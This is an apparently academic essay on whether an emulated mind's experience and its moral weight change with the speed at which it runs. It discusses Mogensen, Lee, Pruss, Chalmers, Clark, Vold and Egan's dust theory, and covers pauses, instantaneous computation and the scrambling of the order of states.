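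If conscious actions and reactions accompany the corresponding functions in the brain, the objective duration of an emulation's experience must change with the speed at which it runs, whatever happens to its felt duration. The thesis assumes nothing else, and this assumption seems modest for anyone who grants that the emulation is conscious.

An example from Lee helps answer the possible objection that her experience then flows faster and she ought to feel the difference. One person watches a two-hour film, while another watches it sped up to last one hour. The two viewers are different kinds of subject, and each moment of the short film is just like the corresponding moment of the long one. More experience goes by per hour for the second viewer, but Lee argues that neither of them feels this rate, because it depends on clock time.

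### Switching the whole mind at once

The gradual series cannot rule out a shift from red to blue, so we might try a sudden change instead. Suppose the cup looks red at factor 1 and blue at factor 1,000. The engineers rerun the coffee break, switching between the two speeds after each simulated second. One second of her life takes a second of clock time, the next takes a millisecond, and the whole run takes just over five minutes. If speed changes the colour, the cup turns blue 300 times while she is looking at it. Her states are the same as in every other run, so she calmly keeps drinking.

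This applies the dancing qualia argument to speed. The engineers can use it because they change the speed of everything in the closed run together, so no part has to keep up with another running at a different speed. Chalmers limited his switch to a small part of the brain because he worried that a larger switch might create a new person. That worry doesn't arise here, because she has the same program, chips and memories before and after the switch, and each state still produces the next.

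We do not normally think that speed affects who someone is, although an opponent could insist that changing it creates a new person, or that two subjects take turns. If a driver's thoughts race during a skid, nobody supposes that a different person stopped the car. A thousandfold change is far larger, but the engineers could reach it in 1% increases, none of which seems enough to replace her with someone else.

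Switching the whole system at once also allows less unnoticed change in experience. Across Chalmers's ten replacements, unnoticed changes could add up to almost ten times the smallest change a person can notice. The speed switch goes from one end of the series to the other in a single step, so any unnoticed change would have to be smaller than the smallest noticeable one.

It therefore closes the loophole about as well as the dancing argument closes the others. Surgeons could use Chalmers's original switch to compare Dave's neurons with silicon running at the same speed, and engineers could then compare that silicon with the same silicon running at any other speed. If both comparisons work, a change of speed cannot noticeably invert qualia. But van Heuveln and colleagues' objection to the original switch also applies to the speed switch, because the woman might remember the cup's earlier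 colour as blue. Anyone who accepts this explanation of how Dave could miss the change will accept it for her too.

The switch has an advantage over the gradual series for examining felt duration. Suppose a metronome in the kitchen ticks once per simulated second, and the engineers change the speed at each tick. She hears an even rhythm. If felt duration matched clock time, every other gap would feel a thousand times longer than the one after it, and she would be badly wrong about a rhythm she was listening to. She would not make this mistake in the gradual series, because all durations within each separate run shrank by the same factor, so her comparisons were true.

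Someone who thinks felt duration matches clock time could reply that a listener has to remember one gap between clicks to compare it with the next, so her error is another mistake about the past. That reply is easier to accept for rhythm than for colour, because a duration is never present all at once. Still, we seem to hear whether a rhythm is even without working it out from memory. The metronome case therefore makes the clock-time view harder to believe, though it does not refute it.

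We learn nothing new from it about objective duration. The gaps actually alternate between a second and a millisecond, and she has no belief about how long they last on the technician's watch.

### One step per century

*The Subject in Subjective Time* points out that physical limits such as the speed of light may restrict how fast a mind can run, but do not prevent it from running slowly. Suppose a machine takes a century to compute each one-millisecond step. A half-second experience would take 50,000 years, and the coffee break would take 60 million. The speed factor is about one in three trillion. Engineers could reach it from factor 1 through 2,893 slowdowns, each making the steps take 1% longer to compute.

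Many people find it hard to believe that a mind running at one step per century could be conscious. Anyone who thinks that the woman is conscious at factor 1 but not at that speed must say what happens in between. If her experience fades, she is wrong about it, like Joe. If it vanishes suddenly, a tiny difference in speed removes it. The same reasons count against these possibilities whether the speed falls or rises.

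In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, which would take him a very long time. Philosophers have disagreed about whether such extreme slowness matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett objects that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that cannot keep up with a changing environment cannot look after itself. Tim Maudlin replies that extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition on thinking or consciousness.

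Both could be right about the woman. Dennett's requirement is about a mind's speed relative to its surroundings, and her surroundings are equally slow. If she leaves milk on the stove, it takes as many steps to boil over as it would at any other speed, so she has time to save it. The same mind controlling a robot in a real kitchen would be far too slow, but that would not show that it had no experience.

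Steven Pinker suggests that we should distrust our intuitions about slow computation. He uses an example from Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which someone waves a magnet and sees no light. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. The person would be wrong to conclude that light is not made of electromagnetic waves.

A sceptic could use the same example to argue that slow computation might still be computation but not be conscious, just as slow waves are still electromagnetic but nobody can see by them. But we can see a wave only if its frequency suits the molecules in our eyes, so visibility depends on how the wave's rate compares with something else. A uniform slowdown preserves all such comparisons within the simulation, so the sceptic needs an example in which the rate matters by itself.

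The question of what the woman feels during one of these centuries resembles a puzzle about slowed pleasures in Pruss (2020), which uses the example of a ticking clock. If a clock runs at half speed, each tick lasts twice as long, and if there is pleasure at every instant of a tick, the slower tick seems to contain twice as much pleasure. The only solution he sees is to deny that pleasures and pains exist at an instant. On this view, they always occupy an interval, and the same pleasurable tick might just take longer.

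On this view, we should not assume that each century has a feeling of its own. One step is only a five-hundredth of a half-second experience, just as one letter is only part of a word, however slowly someone writes it. Lee also thinks that experiences arise from processes that take time, and that a single stage may be too brief to produce one.

But it matters whether "short-lived" refers to clock time or to the number of steps, because a stage that lasts a century is not short by the clock. If a stage could produce a separate experience just by lasting long enough, that experience would have to appear somewhere in the 1% series without the woman thinking or remembering anything about it. Counting steps avoids this problem, because each step is an equally small part of the process at every speed.

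### Parts running at different speeds

So far, every part of the mind has changed speed together. Suppose instead that the engineers move the woman's visual areas to a chip that can run 1,000 times faster than the rest of her brain. If nothing else changes, signals will arrive at the wrong steps, her states will differ, and she may notice. To prevent this, the engineers add buffers that store each signal until the receiving part reaches the right step.

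The visual areas then cannot get far ahead. Suppose signals between them and the rest of the brain take at least ten steps to arrive. The visual chip can compute ten steps beyond the rest in ten microseconds, but to go further it needs signals the rest has not yet sent. From then on, it spends a microsecond computing each step and 999 microseconds waiting. It stays ten steps ahead but advances at the same average rate as everything else.

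A part that receives no signals from the rest can get much further ahead. Suppose the engineers feed a ten-minute film to the earliest stages of her visual system, and these stages only send signals onward. The stages could process the film in 0.6 seconds and store the results in a buffer, while the rest of her brain took ten minutes to use them.

By the technician's watch, the early visual stages process the end of the film nearly ten minutes before the rest of the brain does. If each part produced its own experience as it ran, the woman would see the last scene before hearing most of the soundtrack. She would still believe that the pictures and sound went together, which would be a large error about the structure of her experience. The reasoning that counts against Joe's faded experience therefore also counts against the idea that each part produces its own experience as it runs.

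More plausibly, the early stages supply information that becomes part of an experience only when the rest of the brain uses it. Or perhaps the order in which she experiences things depends on the times her brain represents, not on when each part does its work. Lee favours a view like this. In either case, buffers could change when the parts work relative to one another without changing what she experiences. This gives some support to the organisation premise, even against people who would add relative timing to it.

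Without buffers, a change to one part could affect experience in complicated ways. *The Subject in Subjective Time* presents a thought experiment in which a person's thoughts speed up one by one. At first the person would notice racing thoughts, but eventually the outside world would seem to move in slow motion. The thesis suggests this shift happens when the speedup reaches the thoughts that most intimately make up the person.

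There may be no single point at which this happens, because the brain seems to have several ways of measuring time. Lee discusses the "oddball" illusion, in which an unusual item in a series of identical ones seems to last longer than the others. An unusual sound does not make a light seem to flicker more slowly at the same time. Speeding up a mechanism that times sounds might therefore change how long sounds seem to last without changing how long sights seem to last.

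### Does consciousness need fast connections?

Chalmers and Andy Clark later argued that a mind can extend beyond the body, which might seem to make speed more important. In their example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes a museum's address in a notebook that he always carries. They think the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so the address counts as one of his beliefs even before he looks it up. But they do not think his conscious experience extends into the notebook.

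Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, examines an argument from Chalmers and Clark. Chalmers suggested in 2008 that consciousness may need direct access to information "on an extremely high bandwidth", meaning that a lot of information must pass each second. Clark developed the idea in 2009, comparing the body to a filter that lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones. He argued that stored beliefs do not need such fast connections because, unlike conscious experience, they do not have to be rebuilt from moment to moment.

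Vold replies that computers already process information faster than brains, and that the eyes supply information fast enough to affect experience in real time. But a connection might be fast enough to influence experience without being fast enough to help produce it. She also argues that the parts of a system can work at different speeds as long as each does its job at the right time, as in a wristwatch. A watch's wheels do turn at different speeds, but doubling the speed of just one would ruin the watch. Buffers allow a computer to tolerate such a change.

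A slow run lowers the bandwidth of the connections in the woman's brain as measured by the technician's watch, but they stay as fast as ever compared with the parts they connect. The claim sounds as if it concerns absolute speed because bandwidth is measured per second, but those seconds can be the technician's or the simulation's. Suppose a connection carries 1,000 bits at each step. By the technician's watch, it carries a million bits per second at factor 1 and only about 59,000 at factor 1/17. Per simulated second, it carries a million at both speeds.

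We could distinguish the two readings by slowing Otto's brain without changing the speed of his notebook. Suppose a machine takes five seconds to find an entry and send it to an emulation of Otto. He waits five simulated seconds at factor 1 but only five simulated milliseconds at factor 1/1,000, so a thousand times as much information can reach him per simulated second. If consciousness needs connections that are fast compared with the rest of the mind, slowing Otto down makes the notebook a better candidate for part of its basis. If consciousness needs a certain number of bits per second of clock time, the notebook becomes no better a candidate, and Otto's own brain may become too slow to meet the requirement.

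Clark and Chalmers do not discuss this case, but the relative reading fits what they say better. They are explaining why a notebook differs from a neuron in a human being, and both operate alongside a brain whose speed is roughly fixed. In a passage that Vold quotes, Clark says that neurons are the only suitable basis "just as a matter of contingent fact, in us humans". The relative reading also fits more easily with Chalmers's view that functional organisation determines experience, because the woman's functional organisation does not include a number of bits per second.

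## If two runs feel the same, do they contain the same amount of experience?

If speed invariance is true, the simulated woman's coffee tastes the same at every step of every run. The slowest run might still contain more of that taste than the fastest, just as a jug holds more of the same wine than a glass. By the technician's watch, her ten minutes last 0.6 seconds in the fastest run and nearly three hours in the slowest.

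People who think the two runs contain equal amounts of experience usually argue that the digital mind could not tell the runs apart. Mogensen replies that this depends on which moments we compare. If any comparison is allowed, even a short pain is indistinguishable from a long one.

### Which moments to compare

Two experiences may differ in amount even if they are impossible to tell apart at the end. Mogensen compares someone who has been in pain for six minutes with someone who has been in pain for one minute but falsely remembers five more. In the last minute, neither can tell which case they are in, but the second person has suffered far less.

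Mogensen therefore calls two experiences subjectively indistinguishable if the subject of either one could not know at any point, from how things feel at that moment, that the experience has a property the other lacks at the same point.

The words "the same point" require a rule for pairing the moments of one experience with those of the other. Let t be the number of seconds since the start of the woman's fastest run, and p(t) the moment of the slowest run that we compare with it. We could match the moments by clock time or by step:

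by clock time: p(t) = t

by step: p(t) = 17,000t

The runs are indistinguishable when matched step by step, but easy to tell apart when matched by clock time. Mogensen objects that each matching rule gives its supporters the answer they wanted.

A more neutral rule would count two experiences as indistinguishable if their moments can be paired one to one so that the subject could not tell apart the two moments in any pair. This rule leaves open whether clock time matters. The woman's runs are indistinguishable under it, because matching their moments by step gives such a pairing.

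### One second of pain and two

Mogensen argues that the neutral rule is too permissive. He imagines a mind that feels a pain of constant intensity for exactly one second and then ceases to exist. Its memory reaches back only a few milliseconds, so every moment feels like every other. He compares this with a case in which the same mind has the same pain for two seconds. The function

f(t) = 2t

pairs each moment of the shorter pain with one moment of the longer. The moment at 0.25 seconds goes with the one at 0.5, and the moment at 0.9 with the one at 1.8. There are no moments left over, and the mind could not tell any pair apart, so the neutral rule counts the pains as indistinguishable. Yet the two-second pain seems worse, since it is just like the other at every moment and goes on for twice as long. If so, indistinguishable pains can be unequal.

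A reader of Mogensen's *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* (2024), which summarizes the argument, compared the rule to a plainly false one about numbers. Doubling pairs each number between 0 and 1 with one between 0 and 2, but that doesn't make the two ranges mathematically indistinguishable. Mogensen replied that the rule for experiences also requires that the subject be unable to tell the paired moments apart. Two moments of a constant pain are hard to tell apart, unlike the numbers 0.5 and 1.

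The reply is fair, but the comparison still helps explain what goes wrong. We can pair the points of any two intervals, whatever their lengths, so we can't infer anything about length from the fact that a pairing exists. If we also check that the paired moments feel alike, we learn about the quality of the experience at each moment, but not how much experience there is.

Most experiences can be paired in fewer ways than a constant pain. If every moment of the coffee break is slightly different, the only pairing that works matches each sip with the same sip in the other run. A defender could say the rule holds for experiences like this. But the rule would then need support other than the idea that whatever a subject cannot distinguish must be equal, since the constant pain is a counterexample to that idea.

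### Counting steps

With a program, we can pair steps instead of instants. Suppose a program keeps a mind in one painful state, which it recomputes at every step, and engineers run the program in three ways.

| Run | Steps | Clock time | Clock time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 second | 1 millisecond |
| B | 2,000 | 2 seconds | 1 millisecond |
| C | 1,000 | 2 seconds | 2 milliseconds |

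B runs at the same speed as A for twice as long, so it has 2,000 steps to A's 1,000. C runs at half the speed and has the same 1,000 steps as A, so A's steps can be paired one to one with C's but not with B's. Someone who thinks A and C contain equal amounts of experience can therefore agree with Mogensen that two seconds of pain are worse than one at the same speed, and still hold that slowing a pain down adds nothing to it.

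This considerably weakens Mogensen's example. People who judge the two-second pain worse are probably picturing an ordinary brain, which does twice as much in two seconds as in one, so they are comparing A with B. Both sides agree about that case. They disagree about how A compares with C, and nobody has ordinary experience of that comparison.

But the step rule no longer depends on what the subject can tell. At step 1,500 of run B, the mind has no more evidence that it is in B than a mind in A has at step 500. The runs fail to match only because B has more steps. Anyone who says that extra steps add to the pain but longer steps don't is assuming that the amount of pain depends on the number of steps. Someone else could just as consistently count seconds, and then B and C would contain equal amounts of pain and A half as much.

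If experience depends on functional organisation, the defender's preference for steps is less arbitrary, because each step causes the next. Mogensen's function does not preserve this causal structure when applied to A and B, since it spreads the instants within one step of A over two steps of B. But the defence then depends entirely on the premise about organisation, and the subject's inability to tell the runs apart adds nothing to it. The premise also may not settle the amount of experience. Someone could accept that A and C have the same kind of experience but think that C has more of it, as an organist who holds a key down longer produces more of the same note.

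Steps are also a poor unit by themselves. If engineers rewrote the program with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the same simulated second would contain 10,000 of them, but it would be absurd to conclude that the second hurt ten times as much. The defender should count simulated time instead, which gives one second for A and C and two for B. A real brain has no steps, but we could count events such as neurons firing. *Draft Amnesty Week response to Mogenson on subjective time*, an outline for a master's thesis, points out that if every process in a body slowed down, the number of firings would stay the same, though each would last longer.

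Counting events would not measure the amount of experience in a mind where nothing happened. If a continuous system stayed in exactly the same state, all its rates of change would be zero. Halving its speed would leave them at zero, so it could not have a slower version. One second of its pain would differ from two only in clock time. Perhaps no such system could be conscious. A brain in steady pain does change, since its neurons keep firing while the pain feels constant.

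### Lee's paradox

Mogensen is confident that the longer pain is worse, and so denies that indistinguishable pains must be equal. Lee uses the same kind of pairing but gives weight to the fact that the two pains are indistinguishable, and so doubts that pains have amounts in the way we usually suppose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* distinguishes several views of how experience is spread over time. Some philosophers think that consciousness occupies only a moment and that we are never directly aware of change. Others agree that it is momentary but think that we are directly aware of change. Still others think that consciousness itself extends through time.

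Lee defends an "atomic" view, on which a stream of experience is a series of self-contained experiences, or atoms. Each atom can present a short sequence, such as one note followed by another, without containing a separate experience of each note. Atoms last for some time and may overlap.

If this is right, what a long experience is like depends entirely on what its atoms are like. Lee compares five minutes of constant pain with fifteen. We can pair each atom of the shorter pain with the atom three times as far into the longer one, for example one minute in with three minutes in, and the two atoms in each pair feel the same. Lee also argues that we do not feel clock time itself, so it cannot make the two pains feel different. He therefore accepts the paradox that the two pains do not differ in any felt quality of their own, although almost anyone would choose the shorter.

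Lee's claim is only about the pain itself. The sufferers' reactions to it may well differ. For example, someone fifteen minutes into a migraine may be desperate and remember a long ordeal.

Lee concludes that giving each atom a short duration would not help, because we could pair off overlapping one-millisecond atoms just as easily as instants. If the atoms formed a finite series, like the steps of a program, the longer pain would contain three times as many atoms and the pairing would fail. Lee could still reply that nobody feels the number of atoms.

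On Lee's view, felt length is at most how long an experience seems in retrospect, which has some unattractive consequences. Remembering a pain as short does not seem to make it less bad. Lee mentions reports that some anaesthetics leave patients in pain but stop them from remembering it, which few people would find reassuring. A pain might also seem endless just after it stops and brief by the evening, and on this view there would then be several answers to how long it felt. If the pain was so disorienting that the sufferer has no idea how long it went on, there would be no answer.

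If the pain has no felt length, it is also unclear what such an impression could be of. Lee suggests that it might concern how the pain's objective duration relates to the rate of the brain processes that track time. For the simulated woman, this relation would be the same at every speed, because those processes slow down with everything else.

Lee accepts the other consequences. In his view, nothing we can observe in our own experience contradicts them, because the belief that an hour of pain differs intrinsically from five minutes is a theory about pain. He admits that these consequences are disturbing for anyone who wants to add up pleasures and pains.

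We can avoid them without giving up the atoms by rejecting Lee's assumption that if the longer pain contains more pain, it must feel different. The jug and the glass hold different amounts of wine that tastes exactly the same. Likewise, the amount of a pain might not be one of its felt qualities. Fifteen minutes could then contain more pain than five, but we would still have to choose a way of measuring the amount.

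One suggestion is to divide the pain into parts and count them. The blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) considers the argument that a ten-minute pain is worse than a five-minute one because we can describe it as ten one-minute pains instead of five. The post rejects this as a case for objective duration, because ten pains are worse than five only if all else is equal, and time may be passing at a different subjective rate. The answer can also depend on the choice of unit. If the woman has toothache throughout her slowest run, she has 170 one-minute pains by the technician's watch and ten by the kitchen clock.

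### Does experience come in pieces?

If experience had its own natural units, we could count them. In *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, Pruss (2016) argues that it must have them. In his thought experiment, Alice lives for one hour and feels the same pleasure throughout. Bob lives for two hours and has exactly Alice's experiences in each hour. Chuck has all of Bob's experiences at double speed, so he lives for only one hour.

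Chuck and Bob have the same stream of experience, so it seems their pleasures should be worth the same. Chuck and Alice also live through the same hour and feel the same pleasure at every moment of it, so their pleasures should be worth the same too. It follows that Alice's pleasure is worth as much as Bob's, although Bob has had all of Alice's experiences twice.

Pruss traces the problem to the assumption that pleasure can be continuous, and concludes that it consists of a finite number of pieces. Chuck's hour could then contain twice as many pieces as Alice's. A commenter suggested instead that people judge their lives by their own internal clocks, so they would not accept that two lives are equal just because they contain the same pleasure at every moment of the same hour. Someone who believes in speed invariance could say this too, without needing Pruss's pieces, but would still have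 to explain what Bob and Chuck have twice as much of.

In another blog post, *The Value of Time* (2015), God offers an unborn person a choice between two universes. The person's life would go exactly the same way in both, but everything in one universe happens a trillion times as fast, so an 80-year life takes about 2.5 milliseconds. The author considers whether the two lives might be equally good because they contain the same number of "quanta" of experience. These quanta could not be the smallest units of physical time, if such units exist, because the fast life would contain far fewer of them. They would have to belong to the mind, and the author sees no guarantee that a mind has any.

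Mogensen reviews some evidence that human experience changes in jumps. In one experiment, people watched a stream of vertical lines that contained small sideways offsets. Two offsets in opposite directions cancelled each other out if they came within 450 milliseconds. When there were three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, even though the second was much closer in time to the third than to the first. The brain seems to have combined the first two in one window of time and left the third for the next.

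Counting these windows would be a strange way to measure pain in general, because consciousness doesn't seem to require them. Mogensen asks how many pieces of experience a continuous mind would have. The answer could be none, uncountably many, or one for each uninterrupted stretch of consciousness. If it is one per stretch, then eight hours of pain between two periods of unconsciousness would count as no worse for such a mind than a single second of pain.

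### Pruss's ticking clock

Counting pieces of experience raises a further problem when each piece takes time. Pruss (2020), in *Slowing down pleasures and pains, once again*, uses the example of playing the arcade game Asteroids. He thinks that if the game and his brain slowed down together, he would have the same total amount of fun over a longer time. Yet ten minutes of constant pleasure should be worth twice as much as five, and a five-minute game slowed to half speed lasts ten minutes. If time came in tiny units, the puzzle would get worse, because the slowed game would take up twice as many.

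Suppose instead that the brain contains a clock, and that the player feels pleasure only during its ticks. At ten ticks a second, a five-minute game contains 3,000 ticks, and it still contains 3,000 when slowed to ten minutes. But if each tick lasts 20 milliseconds at normal speed, it lasts 40 in the slowed game, so the ticks add up to one minute of pleasure in the original game and two in the slowed one.

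Pruss shows how there could be no pleasures at an instant by comparing the brain's clock to an electrical signal that alternates between a high and a low voltage. Each drop from high to low, combined with some other state of the brain, makes up one pleasure. In a slowed brain, the drop takes longer but is still one drop. At a single instant, the voltage has only one value, so there is no drop and no pleasure. Pruss expects this to bother presentists, who believe that only the present exists.

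The model describes a consistent way of counting, but it does not show that we should count. A slow drop is one event but lasts twice as long, so Pruss has to stipulate that only the number of drops matters. We would also need to know which clock to use. The brain seems to have several timing mechanisms, and an emulation adds the clock in its processor.

### How much clock time does experience fill?

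People who measure the amount of experience in ordinary time still need to know how much of that time a mind spends experiencing anything. Lowering a processor's clock rate lengthens only the waits between its signals. One reader of Mogensen's summary argued that these waits matter no more than a period of unconsciousness.

Suppose each step of run A consists of 0.2 milliseconds of signals and 0.8 milliseconds of waiting. Suppose also that engineers produce run C by lowering the clock rate, so that each step still has 0.2 milliseconds of signals but 1.8 milliseconds of waiting. Over 1,000 steps, A and C each contain 0.2 seconds of signals, while run B contains 0.4 seconds. If the mind feels pain only while the signals are moving, C contains no more pain than A, even when pain is measured in seconds.

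This result depends on how the engineers slow the program down. If they used half-speed components, the signals would take 0.4 milliseconds per step, and C would contain twice as much pain as A. It would be odd if the method of slowing made a difference, since both versions of C have the same steps and last two seconds.

It can also be hard to say when a computer is waiting. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* describes a graphics chip whose clock ticks about a billion times a second. The chip needs about 30 ticks to reach its nearest store of memory and 200 to 350 to reach the next, so one part may be idle while others work. Experience may not stop during a wait, either. The memory still holds the mind's state, and an experience that takes 500 steps to produce may continue between steps.

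Mogensen considers gaps in human experience for a different reason. He wants to know why a pain might be worse if more frames of experience fit into each second. Perhaps each frame is a short burst of pain, with unconsciousness before the next. If the bursts last x milliseconds and the gaps y milliseconds, pain fills x/(x + y) of the time. At most it could fill all of it, so closing the gaps could increase the pain by no more than a factor of

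(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x

For example, suppose the bursts last 20 milliseconds and the gaps 80. Ten bursts then occur each second, for a total of 200 milliseconds of pain. At 20 bursts a second, the gaps shrink to 30 milliseconds and the pain doubles to 400. At 50, pain fills the whole second, which is five times the original amount, as the formula predicts, and no further increase is possible. For a faster mind to have a million times as much pain in the same clock time, pain at normal speed would have to fill only a millionth of the time. Bursts of 20 milliseconds would then come about five and a half hours apart.

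The calculation assumes that the gaps shrink while the bursts stay the same length, and Mogensen knows of no reason to expect this. In a uniformly sped-up emulation, both would shrink by the same factor. If pain filled a fifth of the time at one speed, it would fill a fifth at every speed, and the slowest run would still contain 17,000 times as much pain as the fastest, measured in clock time.

There is also little evidence for the gaps. The experiment with the lines suggests that what we see changes in jumps, but Mogensen points out that a screen can hold each image until the next one replaces it, leaving no gap. Even if there are gaps, the explanation does not show that felt duration matters in itself, because it measures pain by the clock time the pain fills. The thesis outline makes the same criticism.

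The limit on the increase disappears if the bursts have no length, because 1 + y/x grows without bound as x approaches zero. The outline credits Michael St. Jules with suggesting that we could then count the bursts, so that twice as many would mean twice as much pain. If we instead added up their lengths, the total would be zero, and a lifetime of toothache would count as no pain. Mogensen finds this objection interesting and tentatively replies that it may belong with other puzzles about things that measure zero without being nothing, such as possible events with a probability of zero.

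In *Computationalism and subjective time*, Pruss (2024) describes how an entire life might take no time by the clock. He starts from the Game of Life, a set of rules for filling and emptying the squares of a grid. With a suitable starting pattern, these rules can carry out any computation. He imagines a world where each generation of the grid instantly causes the next one beside it in space, so that the whole computation exists at a single moment. If the right computation is enough for a mind, someone's whole life takes place at that moment, and the person would still experience its events in the usual order.

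Pruss's instantaneous life is the limiting case of speeding up a program. At a speed factor of k, ten simulated minutes take 600/k seconds, which approaches zero as k grows, while the number of steps stays the same. Someone who measures experience by the clock could say that the instantaneous life contains no experience, or that a computation produces a mind only if it is spread over time. Pruss thinks this requirement would be ad hoc for anyone who believes minds are computations, and prefers to conclude that time within a mind need have nothing to do with time outside it. People who already think experience depends on absolute timing would find the requirement natural.

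## If speed makes no difference, do pauses and the order of steps make none either?

The case for speed invariance relies on what stays the same when a program runs faster or slower. Similar reasoning seems to apply to much stranger changes. Moravec writes that a simulation's internal relationships are the same whether it runs "slowly, quickly, intermittently, or even backwards and forwards in time". He concludes that anything, even a rock, can count as a simulation of any possible world. If the argument about speed leads to that conclusion, many people will take that as a reason to reject the argument.

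The table lists some ways of altering the simulated woman's coffee break, beginning with a uniform change of speed.

| Change | Do all the states occur? | Does each state cause the next? | Do they occur in order in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform change of speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The whole run at one instant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stored states in scrambled order | Yes | No | No |
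| States scattered by chance through the universe | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Jumps over some of the steps | No | Only in part | Yes |
| No run at all | No | No | No |

Removing either the connections between the states or the states themselves leads to the bottom row. A change of speed removes neither, so a defender of speed invariance can refuse to go further, but needs a reason for stopping at a particular point.

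### Pausing the run

Suppose engineers stop the computer after step 300,000, when the woman is halfway through her coffee, and restart it a thousand years later. The next state is the same as it would have been without the pause, because the rule depends only on the current state. She takes another sip without noticing the pause. The Copy in Egan's novel considers pausing like this until computers are fast enough for people to visit him without slowing themselves down.

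Campero and colleagues quote their co-author Derek Shiller, who asks whether the experience in such cases stretches over the thousand years or the subject feels nothing in that time. Neither answer threatens speed invariance if "stretches" means only that the experience takes longer by an outside clock. The first would threaten it if the sip felt a thousand years long.

A pause changes the relative timing of the steps, since one step takes about 32 trillion times as long as the others. Someone who thinks experience depends on relative timing could therefore accept speed invariance, which concerns only uniform changes of speed, and still say that the pause alters the sip. But this position is awkward. One way to run the emulation 17 times slower is to compute each step in a millisecond and then wait 16 milliseconds. If 600,000 such waits make no difference, it would be odd if a single wait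 did, just because there were no waits after the other steps.

Ordinary computers also pause programs. Shiller (2023) notes in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* that operating systems routinely save a program's state and use the processor for background tasks. If pauses affected experience, the taste of the woman's coffee could depend on when the computer checked for updates.

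### A life at a single moment

A pause leaves the states in their usual order. Pruss's instantaneous life removes their order in time but keeps the causal relations between them. It uses the rules of the Game of Life, in which a full square stays full if two or three of its eight neighbours are full, and an empty square fills if exactly three are. All other squares are empty at the next step.

A row of three full squares turns into a column. The middle square has two full neighbours and stays full. The end squares have one each, so they empty. The squares just above and below the middle have three, so they fill. At the next step, the column turns back into a row.

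In Pruss's imagined world, "full" and "empty" are two kinds of particle, and each flat layer of particles instantly causes the layer above it, following the same rules. A row in the bottom layer causes a column in the next, which causes a row in the one above that, and so on. On a computer screen, this pattern would appear as a bar flipping back and forth, but in Pruss's world it is a tower of crossed bars, complete at one instant, whose particles vanish straight afterwards. If minds are computations, a tower with a suitable bottom layer could contain the woman's whole coffee break.

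A tower differs from a picture of one because its lower layers affect the layers above. If the particle at one end of the bottom row were missing, the other two would have only one full neighbour each, and every layer above would be empty. Erasing a square at the bottom of a drawing changes nothing higher up. Campero and colleagues suggest that an algorithm described on a wall differs from a running computer partly because the computer's steps happen in time. The tower has no steps in time either, but its layers are causally connected in a way that the description on the wall is not.

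Pruss (2020), in *timeless flow of consciousness*, describes a mechanical version in which perfectly rigid gears compute a whole life with one turn of a crank. The gears all move together, so some results explain others without coming before them. A commenter thought that such cases counted against the view that minds are computations. The commenter argued that if a day begins with an experience of red and ends with an experience of green, then in any stream of experience exactly like it, the green must really come later.

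Pruss replies that time travel would be a counterexample, since a traveller could see red today and then green a century ago. He suggests that the order of causes within a mind might form an inner time as real as the time outside. If so, the woman in the tower would drink her coffee in a real temporal order, although no outside clock could show it.

### Durham's scrambled seconds

Egan's novel also seems to remove the causal links between states. Durham moves his Copy's state ahead by ten seconds and then computes the intervening states in reverse order. *Dust*, an online critique of the novel, quotes a passage in which the program produces moments in the order DBCEA while the Copy experiences them as ABCDE. The Copy infers that cause and effect inside the computer cannot be essential to his experience.

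It is hard to see how a computer could produce the last state first. Egan concedes that it would almost certainly have to compute thousands of states on the way. Ten seconds divided into one-millisecond steps would contain 10,000 states. The last state contains the Copy's memories of those ten seconds, and *Dust* objects that the program cannot calculate the memories without calculating the states that produce them. Working backwards is often impossible too. In the Game of Life, for example, an empty grid and a grid with one full square both lead to an empty grid, so an empty grid could have come from either.

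Egan describes a version that would work. The program could compute all the states in order but in an obscure code, which might disguise how the data correspond to the layout of the brain. It could then translate the results into the usual form, starting with the last state. Egan says he left this out because the idea was already complicated enough for readers.

This version makes the experiment possible but undermines the Copy's inference. During the coded calculation, each state causes the next in the usual order. Most people who think a program could have a mind will say that the code makes no more difference than storing the program's numbers in decimal instead of binary. The Copy therefore lives through ten ordinary seconds before the translation begins. Writing out the states backwards might give him the same experience again, or none. We can't learn which from his report, because the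 coded calculation has already determined what he will say.

### The dust theory

If the order of the states does not matter, perhaps their location does not matter either. The novel opens with Durham watching dust in a sunbeam and remembering another from forty years before. For a moment, putting the two scenes side by side seems to make as much sense as following time from one instant to the next. According to the novel's "dust theory", a mind's states could turn up anywhere in space and time, in any order, and the mind would still experience them as a continuous life.

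An obvious objection to the dust theory is that scattered states do not cause one another. Egan answers that, on this theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states. But a correlation has to hold across many cases, as when flames regularly follow the striking of matches. If a patch of dust on Mars happens to match the woman's state 12 and a cloud over Peru happens to match state 13, we have only picked out two things that fit, because patches like that do not regularly go with clouds like that.

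*Dust* argues that the information the states were supposed to supply comes entirely from picking them out, because the instructions for finding them must already contain it. Three squares, each full or empty, can form eight patterns, and it takes three yes-or-no answers to specify one of them. A pattern of a trillion squares takes a trillion answers. Moravec makes a similar point about a library of all possible books, where finding a book takes as much effort as writing it. The task becomes trivial if we can also choose how to read what we find. *The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) points out that, in a suitable language, the single digit "0" specifies every possible universe.

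A believer can reply that this shows only how hard it would be for us to find these minds. Moravec thinks the characters in the library's books can appreciate their own existence without a reader. But if so, there are minds for every possible arrangement of dust. Egan has not heard a convincing refutation of the theory on purely logical grounds, but he does not take it very seriously, mainly because our universe is too orderly. If the theory were true, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a lawful world by billions to one, so we should expect to see chaos.

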